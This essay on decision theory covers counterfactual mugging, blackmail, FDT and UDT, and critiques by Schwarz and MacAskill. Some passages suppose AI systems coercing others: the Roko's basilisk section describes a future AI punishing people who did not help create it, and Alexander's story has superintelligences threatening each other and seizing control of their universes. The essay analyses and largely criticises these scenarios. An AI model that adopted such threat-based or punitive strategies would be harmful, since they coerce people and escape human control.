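Others doubted that "first" means anything for agents who can read each other's programs. A program that would refuse has been that way since somebody wrote it, even if it has never considered blackmail. But the same is true of a program that would threaten regardless, so this argument removes the race to commit first but doesn't determine who wins. The model shows that blackmail works if the blackmailer has the better position, but it does not explain how he got that position.

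### Looking for a baseline

The familiar advice not to give in to blackmail is useful only if you can recognise blackmail. Strictly, blackmail is a threat to reveal a secret and extortion is the wider term, but decision theorists mostly use the two interchangeably, and LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page covers both. In 2010, Nesov and other contributors to the site tried to distinguish blackmail from trade.

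They began with a baseline, what would happen if the other person left you alone. A blackmailer makes you choose between two outcomes that are both worse for you than the baseline, and he prefers one of them. In a trade, you end up better off than at the baseline. Nesov's difficulty was that by the time you decide, the other person has already approached you, so the baseline is no longer possible. It is unclear why an outcome that can't occur should affect your choice between the two that remain.

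The baseline can also be hard to identify. Suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning child only if you pay him $1,000. If he did nothing, the child would drown, so his offer counts as a trade, although most people would call it extortion. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of putting lives at risk, and who is right depends on whether the baseline is firefighting or no firefighting.

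One reader suggested that you could tell threats from trades by asking what the other person would do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives. A decent passer-by would rescue the child anyway, so his demand for money is extortion, while someone who doesn't care about children would walk on, so his demand is a trade. The reader noticed that this test rewards cruelty. If people pay for offers but refuse threats, it helps to become someone who would enjoy doing the damage anyway, because sparing them then counts as a service.

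The coin-tossing threateners show that a baseline alone can't determine whether you should pay. One threatener plays with everyone and the other only with compliers, but both leave you worse off than if they had left you alone, whether you comply or are punished for refusing. A baseline definition therefore counts both as blackmail, although the better policy is to comply with the first and refuse the second. Nesov's mugger is on the opposite side of the baseline from the threatener that plays with everyone, yet the better policy is to pay both.

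Another reader's test comes closer. You want a trader to choose you, but a threatener to choose somebody else. Buying from traders encourages them to stock things you may need, while paying blackmailers encourages them to look for more of your secrets. This test accounts for how your policy affects the offers and threats you receive, which made the difference in the calculation. Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is just our name for situations where we intuitively feel we shouldn't cooperate. If so, the label can't be a reason to refuse, because we have to decide that we should refuse before we can apply it.

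### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein used blackmail in 2015 to argue that CDT is inadequate. Their "counterfactual blackmail" involves no coin toss. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market. An AI researcher known for honesty obtains its source code and can now predict it perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the AI can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when quite sure that the AI will pay.

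Once the virus is out, an AI that follows CDT compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million and pays. The researcher foresees this and therefore releases the virus. An AI that would refuse to pay never faces the virus. Soares and Fallenstein therefore found CDT's advice unsatisfactory.

The coin-tossing threatener and the researcher exploit different agents. After tails, the coin-tosser can't harm you further, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay. The researcher's virus has yet to do its damage, so updating gives the AI a reason to pay. A follower of UDT refuses if he expects researchers to be selective. But if a share f of them would release the virus whatever they predicted, and the damage is exactly $150 million, complying is the better policy only when f is above two thirds. This threshold is much higher than 1 percent because the demand is large compared with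 the harm.

As with Omega, an AI that follows CDT would pay to bind itself before anyone steals its code. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a reason to choose by policy.

Their "retro blackmail" shows that the ability to rewrite itself may not protect an AI from blackmail. The researcher steals the AI's original code, then gives the AI a chance to modify itself before deciding whether to release the virus. An AI that would use this chance to make itself refuse to pay would be safe, because the researcher could foresee the change from the original code. But an AI that follows CDT reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on a copy whose behaviour it cannot influence. If the copy would leave itself unmodified, the researcher will release the virus whatever the AI does, and the AI will lose $150 million instead of $100 million if it has made itself refuse.

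If the AI is sure that this is what the copy would do, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. Soares and Fallenstein add that an updateless form of CDT also fails here, although it refuses in the original problem. To succeed, the AI has to treat its own choice and the copy's as the output of one computation, as UDT and FDT do.

*Functional Decision Theory* restates the problem with smaller sums and an imperfect predictor. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and you $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless you send her $1,000 within a day, and once the program is running she cannot stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 9 times in 10,000, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing. It recommends paying if the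 error rate is above 0.1 percent. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as a rate at which one should pay, which appears to be a slip for 0.11.)

At the lower error rate, someone who follows FDT will occasionally find the program running. He knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that paying $1,000 would save him from losing $1,000,000, but he still refuses. This is much harder to accept than giving Omega $100, and Schwarz has called the theory's advice about blackmail "insane". The defence is the same as for paying Omega, except that here most people who follow the policy will never receive the demand.

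### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein also described a form of blackmail that exploits EDT but not CDT. *Functional Decision Theory* calls it "XOR blackmail", after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts whether you would pay $1,000 if you received a certain letter. The letter explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

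1. you have no termites, and you will pay on receiving the letter;
2. you have termites, and you will not pay.

The letter arrives. Should you pay?

A follower of EDT pays. Given that the letter came, paying means there are no termites, so she loses only $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying does not change whether there are termites. A follower of FDT also refuses. Her decision affects whether she gets the letter, since the predictor responds to it, but not whether she has termites.

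CDT and FDT differ on what would have happened if you had chosen otherwise. Suppose you refuse to pay, and you do have termites. According to CDT, if you had paid, you would still have received the letter and would still have termites, so an infallible predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, if you had paid, the letter would never have come, but you would still have termites.

Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. People who would pay lose $1,000,000 when they have termites and $1,000 when they don't, because they get the letter only when they don't have termites. Their average loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990. People who would refuse lose $10,000 on average. An updateless form of EDT would also recommend refusing, since before the letter comes, being someone who pays is no evidence about termites.

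The original example has larger sums. An AI investor thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher demands $100 million in a letter of the same kind. An investor that would refuse to pay loses $0.6 million on average, while one that would pay loses $100.2 million, nearly all of it to the researcher.

EDT's defenders can answer that among people who receive the termite letter, those who pay are much better off than those who refuse. This is true and resembles the one-boxers' argument from the Predictor's record. But payers receive the letter only if their houses have no termites, and refusers only if theirs do, so the comparison leaves out payers whose houses are infested.

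A familiar defence of EDT in the smoking case is that a smoker can notice her craving before she decides. If the gene makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, smoking then gives her no further evidence about the gene. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that such self-knowledge doesn't help EDT in the termite case. Even if someone is almost certain she will pay, refusing would still mean she has termites, because the predictor's rule for sending letters guarantees it.

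The letter is not really a threat, because the predictor does no damage and never offers to prevent any. A follower of EDT pays $1,000 and gets only good news in return. In a related puzzle on LessWrong, Omega hands you a button that will get you tortured to death if you press it. Omega gives you the button only if you will press it and humanity survives, or if you will not press it and humanity has destroyed itself. An unselfish follower of EDT will press it and die without saving anyone.

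### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a powerful future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but not helped to create it, to give them a reason to help. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made "Roko's basilisk" far better known. Like the other threats here, the AI would do harm in a future where it exists unless you had complied beforehand. There are several reasons to think the threat fails. Once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources without changing what they did. An AI that kept to policies might punish them anyway, but only if the policy had influenced people in the past. Those people couldn't examine a mind that nobody had yet built, so their guess about what it would do would be the same whether or not it would really punish them. An AI that threatened only people who might comply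 would also have no reason to threaten anyone who would refuse regardless. And it is just as easy to imagine an AI that would punish people for having helped its rival.

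## The puzzle in stories and parables, 2010 to 2026

Threats like these soon appeared in fiction. In a short story posted on LessWrong in May 2011, an aide named Fred wakes General Thud to tell him that aliens have landed and that Earth must surrender. The aliens are 2,376 black spheres, two inches across and so flimsy that one crumbles to sand in the general's hand. They can do nothing but compute. A few people once copied their brains into a computer, the aliens picked up the data with radio telescopes, and the spheres are now torturing a trillion simulated copies of those people. They will continue until humanity marches all ten billion of its citizens into death camps. Fred has studied the spheres and is sure that the torture is real. He adds up the suffering on both sides and recommends surrender, but Thud fires him and goes back to sleep.

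Nobody in the story tosses a coin or makes a forecast, and the torture is already under way. But one reader pointed out that the right answer still depends on another branch, in which the aliens expected Thud to refuse and never threatened him. If being someone who refuses makes such an ultimatum much less likely, Thud is right to refuse, but if it makes no difference, he should surrender. The story leaves this open, so readers rely on the feeling that one shouldn't give in to blackmail, which comes from experience with human blackmailers. If each tortured copy counts as much as one death, then by the general arithmetic for threateners, surrender is the better policy once more than 1 percent of such aliens would torture the copies whatever they expected Thud to do.

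In the second half, Fred works as a short-order cook and has nightmares about the copies. His analyst gets him to agree that Thud's indifference is consistent, then gives him a list of steps for changing his own preferences. The apparent lesson is that people who care about simulated people are easy to exploit and would be better off not caring.

Several readers rejected this. One noted that the absurd conclusion depends on two assumptions, that simulated people matter and that you should give in to such threats, and that the story gives no reason to drop the first rather than the second. Another gave a version without simulations, in which the aliens kidnap 90 percent of humanity and order the rest to kill themselves. Almost any preference can expose you to threats like these. For example, if you hated heaps with a non-prime number of pebbles, aliens could blackmail you by building some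 and sending you pictures.

Changing his values might not even protect Fred, because the aliens could suspect that the change was incomplete, and they lose nothing by threatening him. It is also unclear what the change would achieve. Another reader observed that Fred should probably keep his present preferences if he wants them satisfied, and that if he wants his future ones satisfied, he should make himself prefer the world exactly as it is.

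### Leverage without existing

The writer Scott Alexander came closer to the puzzle in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. An artificial mind called 9-tsiak wakes near the centre of a galaxy 2.3 billion years ago. It reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) and that any older one could destroy it, so it simulates the oldest one, which it fears most, and tries to negotiate the terms of its surrender in advance.

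The simulated Older Brother replies that he was frightened too when he first woke, since he had no more reason to think himself the oldest than 9-tsiak has. He describes two stars a thousand light years apart, each with a civilisation about to build a superintelligence. A mind that wakes at one star can't tell whether it is the first or a rival is already on its way. If both resolve that the stronger will protect the values of the weaker, each can be nearly certain of survival instead of facing an even chance of annihilation, while giving up only a little. 9-tsiak accepts the arrangement.

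Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the civilisation that would one day build him, in case he does not exist yet. 9-tsiak answers that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother says that if he does exist, he will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared his makers had he not existed. 9-tsiak objects that by then he would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Older Brother cites Parfit's hitchhiker and says he will act as if his choices could determine whether he ever comes into being. 9-tsiak gives way and promises to leave every inhabited system untouched and to hide its own works from view. In the last scene, set in 2114, a man named Alban asks the Demiurge, a sixty-year-old machine god, why no aliens ever reached Earth, and the Demiurge answers that it was responsible.

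Older Brother is a counterfactual terrorist who would do harm in the branch where he already exists, and who demands that planets be left alone in the branch where he does not. Each side predicts the other by simulating it or reasoning about it. But the story leaves out the condition that makes Nesov's puzzle hard, because 9-tsiak promises before it knows whether anyone is older, like someone whom Omega asks to commit before he sees how the coin landed. The choice would be harder if 9-tsiak later became certain that it was the first and then found an inhabited planet that it wanted. Alexander skips from the promise to 2114, so we never see that choice.

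Loquat, a commenter on the repost, argued that an AI thinking about all this already exists, so nothing it does can undo its creation. Loquat thought it might do better to make peace with the rival AIs it meets and conquer every species that has not yet built one, much as firms collude to control a market. Loquat added that punishing such an AI would be dangerous, because it might have more resources than the punisher. Another commenter, Chevron, first defended the promise by comparing it to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but then conceded that an AI that knows it exists is like a player who can already see the money in the box.

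A third objection, from the commenter aphyer, is that the bargain assumes the machines get diminishing returns from what they want. An AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of filling the whole universe with paperclips to the certainty of filling half of it. Nesov's puzzle doesn't need this assumption, because Omega offers a hundred times what it asks for.

### Keltham's pain

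In *Project Lawful*, a very long story by Yudkowsky and a co-author who writes as lintamande, a character named Keltham faces the question that Fred's analyst raised. Keltham comes from a world that teaches everyone decision theory, and finds himself in a fantasy world where many of the dead go to Hell. By the thread called *the meeting of their minds*, he is prepared to destroy all of Creation to end this. Pharasma, the goddess who rules Creation, might offer him a compromise to stop him.

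The thought of killing trillions of innocent people torments Keltham. He has enough control over his mind to make himself hurt less, but he leaves the emotion in place so that it can affect his final decision. If he hurt less, he would be more willing to destroy the world, and Pharasma might conclude that he had altered himself to extort concessions from her. After magic makes him wiser, he finds a way to avoid feeling the emotion for the time being, but he intends to feel it again when it might affect how Pharasma judges him.

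Pharasma is the predictor here, and Keltham's keeping his pain corresponds to paying in counterfactual mugging. The counterfactual that matters is what he would have done if he had never tampered with himself. This bears on the loophole that lets a blackmailer gain by becoming someone who would do the damage anyway. Pharasma closes the loophole if she judges Keltham by the preferences he had before he started planning how to influence her, which she can do only because she can tell where his preferences came from. This is believable in a setting where magic can read minds, and Keltham's companion Carissa reads his thoughts throughout the scene.

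The same passage explains why a consistent agent would hardly ever accept the analyst's list. Suppose you expect to act the same way whether or not you change your values. In some unlikely circumstances the changed version of you would still act differently, and by your present values that is a loss with nothing to offset it. Keltham adds that a consistent agent never needs to bind itself, because if it would benefit from predictably doing something, it can just do it. UDT's supporters would describe paying Omega the same way. In the story this is a fact about minds that Keltham understands and less consistent people do not, and nobody argues for keeping the $100.

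### God asks for five dollars

Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (1 April 2018) puts God in Omega's role. God tells you that He decided yesterday to toss a coin today. If it came up heads, He would ask you for $5. If it came up tails, He would give you $1,000,000, but only if He predicted that you would pay on heads. His predictions are always right. The coin came up heads. Will you give Him the $5?

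These stakes favour paying far more strongly than Nesov's. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 5 = $499,997.50, and paying would be the better policy even if God were right only 50.001 percent of the time. But Nesov's Omega leaves the galaxy, while Alexander never says that you won't meet God again. Most people would expect God to remain, and anyone who wants His good opinion has an ordinary reason to hand over $5. Even so, Alexander reports that most people who hear the problem aren't tempted to pay.

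His argument for paying has three steps. First, if you were designing an AI, you would want it to pay. Second, for the same reason, you should turn yourself into someone who pays, starting now. Third, if making a decision is like settling what kind of person you are, you should also pay when God takes you by surprise. A causal theorist can accept the first two steps and reject the third.

Alexander then replaces the coin with the distribution of wealth. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Beforehand, the poor person had resolved that if he became the rich one, he would give the other money if and only if he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. He turned out to be poor, and he asks whether the rich person will give him something anyway. In this version of the puzzle, the poor person is the predictor, their fortunes are reversed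 in the other branch, and the payment is a gift to the poor person.

Alexander thinks that people who would pay God might agree to this too, and that it gets us most of the way to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Alexander admits that he ignores some complications, such as whether a poor person can predict what the rich one would have done, and whether the poor person made any such resolution before he knew that he was poor. Arthur O'Dwyer (2018), in *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”*, quoted the passage with approval, though he thought the beginning and end of the essay silly. His title goes further than Alexander did by equating the mugging with charity, but he offers no argument of his own.

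The mugging resembles the veil in one respect, since both involve doing what you would have chosen before you knew your position. But the payer's position differs between the two. Suppose the rich person has $100,000 a year, the poor person has $10,000, the gift is $1,000, and the predictions are accurate.

| Policy | If you are lucky | If you are unlucky |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | Gain $10,000 | Lose $100 |
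| Refuse Omega | $0 | $0 |
| Give to the poor person | Have $99,000 | Have $11,000 |
| Refuse to give | Have $100,000 | Have $10,000 |

The rich person pays when he is lucky, so giving is a kind of insurance, whereas Omega's victim pays when he is unlucky, which makes paying Omega a gamble at excellent odds. The gift leaves your average income at $55,000, so agreeing to it in advance is worthwhile only if an extra $1,000 means more to you when you are poor than when you are rich. Rawls expected people behind the veil to make the worst outcome as good as possible, and that rule recommends giving to the poor person but refusing Omega.

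The poor person's bargain also leaves some people out. He would have helped only those who would have helped him. A rich person who reasons the same way owes nothing to a poor miser, or to a baby who could not have resolved to help anyone. A principle chosen behind the veil could protect both.

In the LessWrong parable *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, Omega has abducted you and an alien and tossed a coin to decide which of you makes a choice, and the coin picked you. You can give up an arm so that both of you go home, and neither of you will remember anything. A commenter objected that this isn't a counterfactual mugging, and the author agreed. Chance assigned the roles, as behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but nobody acts on a prediction of what you would do, so giving up your arm doesn't benefit you in the branch where the alien chooses. Most real giving to strangers is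 like this. The rich person in Alexander's example has a selfish reason to be generous only because someone in the other branch rewards generosity.

Even someone who accepts the comparison has to decide which lottery to imagine. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of comments on Alexander's essay, gives an example in which the choice matters. Wei Dai used veil-of-ignorance reasoning to conclude that we might care less about leaving the vast resources of space unused. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it to give more weight to views that emphasise the long-term future, because they are relatively neglected. In the original mugging, you don't have to choose a lottery, because Omega tells you that there was a coin and what the stakes were.

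### From charity to God

The essay goes on to argue that something very much like God exists. Alexander says he chose the date partly because on April Fools' Day you can always claim to be joking. The argument needs several assumptions besides the mugging:

1. Every logically coherent mathematical universe exists, and the simpler ones exist "more".
2. In each universe, life eventually builds a superintelligence that takes complete control.
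3. These minds can work out what the others are like and bargain without any contact, because each can predict what the other would agree to. This is called acausal trade.
4. Instead of making separate trades, they merge their values. If one wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and their strengths are 60 to 40, both adopt the goal of making the two in that proportion.
5. They may give the weak more weight than their strength would earn them, as insurance against having been weak themselves.
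6. If everyone counts in this way, the merged mind will maximise the total utility of all who join, which Alexander identifies with the moral law, at least as utilitarians see it.
7. It can reward people in universes it doesn't control by simulating them at the moment of death, so that their consciousness continues in the simulation.

The result is an all-powerful mind, identical to the moral law, that watches how people behave and may reward them after they die.

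Issawiki calls something loosely like the pact plausible but raises objections to most of the steps. Several competing AIs might share a universe, with none in full control. Two superintelligences might merge their values only with each other. If most civilisations fail to give their AIs the values they intended, the average of those values could look alien to us. An AI that starts out following CDT will not rewrite itself to follow UDT, so the others could not influence it and would have no reason to include it.

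The mugging enters at the fifth step, where it supports the argument less than Alexander suggests. If each of the two AIs was equally likely to be the stronger, and they share 60 to 40 by strength, each expects (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50 percent on average. If they share equally, each gets 50 percent for certain. An AI that values every paperclip equally gains nothing from equal weights, for the reason aphyer gave about 9-tsiak's bargain. An AI that values each additional paperclip less would prefer equal weights before it knew which of the two was stronger. But once the stronger AI knows that it is stronger, it loses a sixth of its share by accepting equal weights, and it will accept them only if it already thinks that it should keep to the policy it would have chosen in ignorance. The conclusion about God therefore can't be a reason to pay in the mugging, since the fifth step already assumes that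 one should.

The seventh step depends on Alexander's suggestion that two copies of a mind may share a single consciousness, so that an AI running a million copies of you already holds nearly all of your consciousness. The commenter RavenclawPrefect asked what would then happen if someone made a perfect replica of you on the Moon. If Alexander were right, you would instantly become half as conscious on Earth, however far away the replica was.

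### What the setting supplies

The final scene of *The Demiurge's Older Brother* shows a beneficiary, Alban, who is alive because 9-tsiak kept its promise. Nesov's puzzle has no such person, since nobody receives Omega's $10,000. A reader who has met Alban will probably be glad he is alive, which makes it easier to feel that a branch nobody chose could matter. But Alban is as real as 9-tsiak within the story, and Nesov made his coin deterministic to exclude any such beneficiary.

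A whole society of payers has a similar effect. A LessWrong reader who thought the puzzle absurd suggested trying it on ordinary people and then at a LessWrong meeting, to see who came out ahead. Somebody answered that the people at the meeting would come out ahead by $4,950 each on average, provided that the experimenter really handed out the rewards. With a hundred payers at the meeting, about fifty would lose $100 and about fifty would win $10,000. Both outcomes then occur within the same group, so it is easy to see why the group would want its members to pay. Someone who has just lost his toss is still $100 poorer, but Von Korff's traveller, who meets a beggar or a god every day, will soon collect a gold coin himself.

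Stories can also declare a predictor reliable, but readers may not fully believe it. In *Newcomb University*, a one-act play by the philosopher Adam Elga (2019), a causal decision theorist named Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into outlets. Each outlet scans your brain as you approach. If it predicts that you will touch it, you get a shock for touching and a slightly worse one for not touching. If it predicts that you won't, you hear a pleasant melody if you touch it, and nothing happens if you don't. Touching is better either way, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while the freshmen walk past unharmed.

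His colleague Professor Evidentia follows EDT. She wants to give a visitor, Ms Neutra, one painful shock for her own good. A week earlier, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do it and, if it predicted that she would not, gave Neutra twenty shocks. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. If Evidentia knew, she would see no point in the shock and would not give it, and the device would have predicted that.

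Neutra thinks both professors are out of their minds, and many in the audience will agree. But the two choices have the same structure, so it is hard to find a decision theory on which both are irrational. Elga conjectures that details of the staging mislead us in at least one scene. We are supposed to trust the professors, but we may suspect that the outlets are ordinary and the device is just a smoke detector. If the professors took that suspicion seriously enough, stopping would be rational under both CDT and EDT.

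Elga was writing about Newcomb's problem, but readers of the mugging can make the same mistake. Someone who balks at giving Omega $100 may be picturing a con man, as Nesov's first commenters suspected. A plot can also mislead readers in the other direction. Readers of Alexander's story learn in the last scene that the bargain with Older Brother worked, but 9-tsiak had only its own simulation to rely on.

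## The case for keeping the money and the replies, 2017 to 2025

Before 2017, the argument for paying Omega had appeared mostly in blog posts and workshop notes, and few academic philosophers had discussed it. That year, Yudkowsky and Soares published *Functional Decision Theory* for academic readers. The philosophers who replied said little about the counterfactual mugging, but most of their objections apply to it.

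### What followers of FDT are supposed to gain

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when somebody enters 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both compute the same sum. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the two answers "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators are also pink, their colours are only correlated, because making one a different colour would not have changed the other.

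A follower of FDT treats her decision as the output of a function. She imagines the function producing each possible output, works out how everything that depends on the function would change, and picks the output with the best result. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because an accurate forecast of her choice depends on the function. She also smokes when a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, because whether she has the gene does not depend on the function. Neither CDT nor standard EDT gives both answers.

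Yudkowsky and Soares do not include the counterfactual mugging among the nine dilemmas they work through, but their formula implies that a follower of FDT pays. Like Dai's algorithm, the formula uses an observation only to identify which output the agent is choosing, so heads keeps its prior weight even after Omega announces tails.

The paper gives two examples of paying, Parfit's hitchhiker and the two full transparent boxes, and in both the payer also gains. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the cases have the same structure, and that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are probably reacting to how the stories are told. The paper's closest case to the mugging is the blackmail letter sent by mistake, where a follower of FDT still refuses to pay.

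Their main argument is that followers of FDT get more of what they want. They suggest that you would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed it, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her in case she believed them and did worse.

One of their examples against CDT concerns a traveller who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can flee to Aleppo for $1,000, but Death has perfectly predicted where she will be. A follower of FDT stays and saves the $1,000. A follower of CDT treats Death's destination as fixed, so the more she expects to be in one city, the more reason she has to choose the other. Under a repair proposed by the philosopher James Joyce, she settles on about even odds for each city. Somebody then offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that would give her a real 50 percent chance of escaping.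 She declines because she already calculates her chance of escaping as about 50 percent, although she knows that without the coin she will die.

### Rational people and rational acts

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out. You can keep it secret with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

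Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who face the same choice, followers of CDT do better. They pay the $1 and escape ruin, and they take an extra $1,000 from the transparent boxes whether the other box is full or empty. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if you also count how their character affects the choices they face. Schwarz thinks this second comparison is reasonable, but it helps an engineer decide which agent to build and doesn't settle what the agent should do once it is in a particular situation.

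In counterfactual mugging, among people who have seen the coin land tails, those who refuse to pay do better than those who pay, but an engineer who builds an agent before the toss should build one that pays.

Even an engineer designing an agent has an alternative to FDT. Schwarz points out that a person who follows CDT can refuse to pay a blackmailer if she is proud and would rather be ruined than give in. Similarly, a prisoner who follows CDT will cooperate with her clone if she cares as much about the clone's sentence as about her own. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation almost never arises.

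FDT can even leave a person worse off for life, in a case that Schwarz calls Procreation. You are deciding whether to have a child, which would make you miserable, though you would still rather live miserably than never have existed. There is an 80 percent chance that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and otherwise he would have had you anyway. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to you, a life with a child 40, and never existing 0. If FDT recommends having children, you exist and get 40. If it recommends against having them, you have a 20 percent chance of existing, which is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. FDT therefore recommends having the child. But you already exist, so you would get 100 by following CDT and staying childless.

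A reader replied in 2019 that FDT still does better, because it makes its followers more likely to exist. He argued similarly that if a blackmailer is nearly always right, followers of FDT hardly ever receive the demand, so their losses are rare. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he did not think this was the right test. He preferred to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He could see no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in Procreation.

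In 2020, a reader passed on to Schwarz another reply, that the person facing the blackmailer might be a hypothetical version of you instead of the real one. If you refuse, the demand was probably never made, so you are probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. *Notes on Can You Control the Past* argues, by contrast, that if your algorithm runs in several places, there is no further fact about which one is really you. That may be right about copies that exist, but in Nesov's game nobody exists on heads to collect the $10,000.

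### What if the function had answered differently?

A follower of FDT has to imagine a function giving an output it does not give, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to do this, and Schwarz had three worries about it. The first is that anything follows from a false mathematical statement, as with the digits of pi. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends taking two would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square.

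Second, someone who supposes an impossibility while still believing elementary arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubted this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

The third worry is that it is unclear what else to change when you suppose that FDT recommends paying Omega, such as whether it also recommends paying blackmailers. If the two recommendations change together, a follower of FDT might refuse to pay Omega only because she wants to be someone who refuses blackmail.

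William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, added to these worries in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He wrote that when he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, its laws of nature are so different that it has no atoms and nothing of value. He called FDT "a promissory note" without an account of how else to imagine such a world.

These objections weaken FDT more than they weaken the case for paying. Schwarz asked why one should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible. That is enough in the original mugging, where you can compare people who would pay with people who would refuse and get the usual expected gain of $4,950 from paying, without imagining that a function had a different output. An impossible supposition becomes hard to avoid only when a digit of pi replaces the coin.

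### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill also devised an example called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. If she predicted the right box, she put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she left it empty. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box and therefore put a bomb in the left. If you take the left box, you will burn slowly to death. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

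FDT recommends the left box, even though you have read the note and could save yourself for $100. Always taking the right box costs $100 each time, while always taking the left box is free but kills you in one case in 10²⁴. The left box is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴).

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you most. The principle also forbids paying Omega, because after tails you know both payoffs.

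Defenders of FDT answered that Guaranteed Payoffs forbids too much. It tells Parfit's hitchhiker to keep his money once he is in town, since he then knows the payoffs, and a driver who foresees this will leave him in the desert. Another reply described a bet in which a good predictor offers you $2 if you call a coin toss correctly, and you owe it $1 if you don't. Neither of you can force the other to pay, but the predictor will pay only if it predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents a game on average, while someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never collects anything. The bet is much like the mugging, except that you call the coin and so may feel that you have agreed to pay if you lose, whereas Nesov's victim agreed to nothing.

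*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) stressed that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. It quoted a comment that compared MacAskill's argument to calling plane crash victims foolish for boarding the plane. The comparison is unfair to MacAskill because the passengers didn't know the plane would crash, whereas you have read the note about the bomb.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, denies that you know you will burn. Its argument begins with a simpler case. Omega tosses a coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. When you wake up, you can take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin came up heads and a $100 fine if it came up tails. You should take the box, because it is worth $4,950 on average. It makes no sense to ask what you should do if the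 coin came up tails, since you cannot tell which room you are in.

According to the post, you are in the same position with the bomb, because you might be the predictor's simulation, reading a simulated note. Suppose she always shows her simulation that note, and you are someone who would take the left box. The simulated you reads the note every time, but the real you reads it only when she has predicted wrongly. So if you are reading it, you are almost certainly the simulation, and taking the left box will make her leave it empty.

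The post treats the mugging the same way, reviving the older suggestion that you might be part of Omega's forecast. The argument is weaker here even if we grant its assumptions, since the chance that you are simulated is only one half. It also requires Omega to tell somebody something false, although Nesov stipulated that Omega is perfectly honest.

A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* proposed changing the Bomb problem so that the predictor studies your brain without simulating it. FDT would still recommend the left box, but you would have no particular reason to think you were a simulation. Another commenter replied that FDT doesn't depend on doubt about whether you are a simulation. If so, that doubt cannot be what justifies taking the left box or paying Omega.

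Commenters on the same post also noticed a flaw in the story. If you were determined to do the opposite of whatever the note predicted, a predictor who always left a truthful note would always be wrong. One argued that truthful notes would therefore have to be extremely rare, and that FDT would usually recommend the right box after a note warning of a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a version without this flaw, in which the boxes are transparent and Omega predicts only what you would do on seeing a bomb in the left one. In that version, FDT again recommends the left box, even though you can see the bomb.

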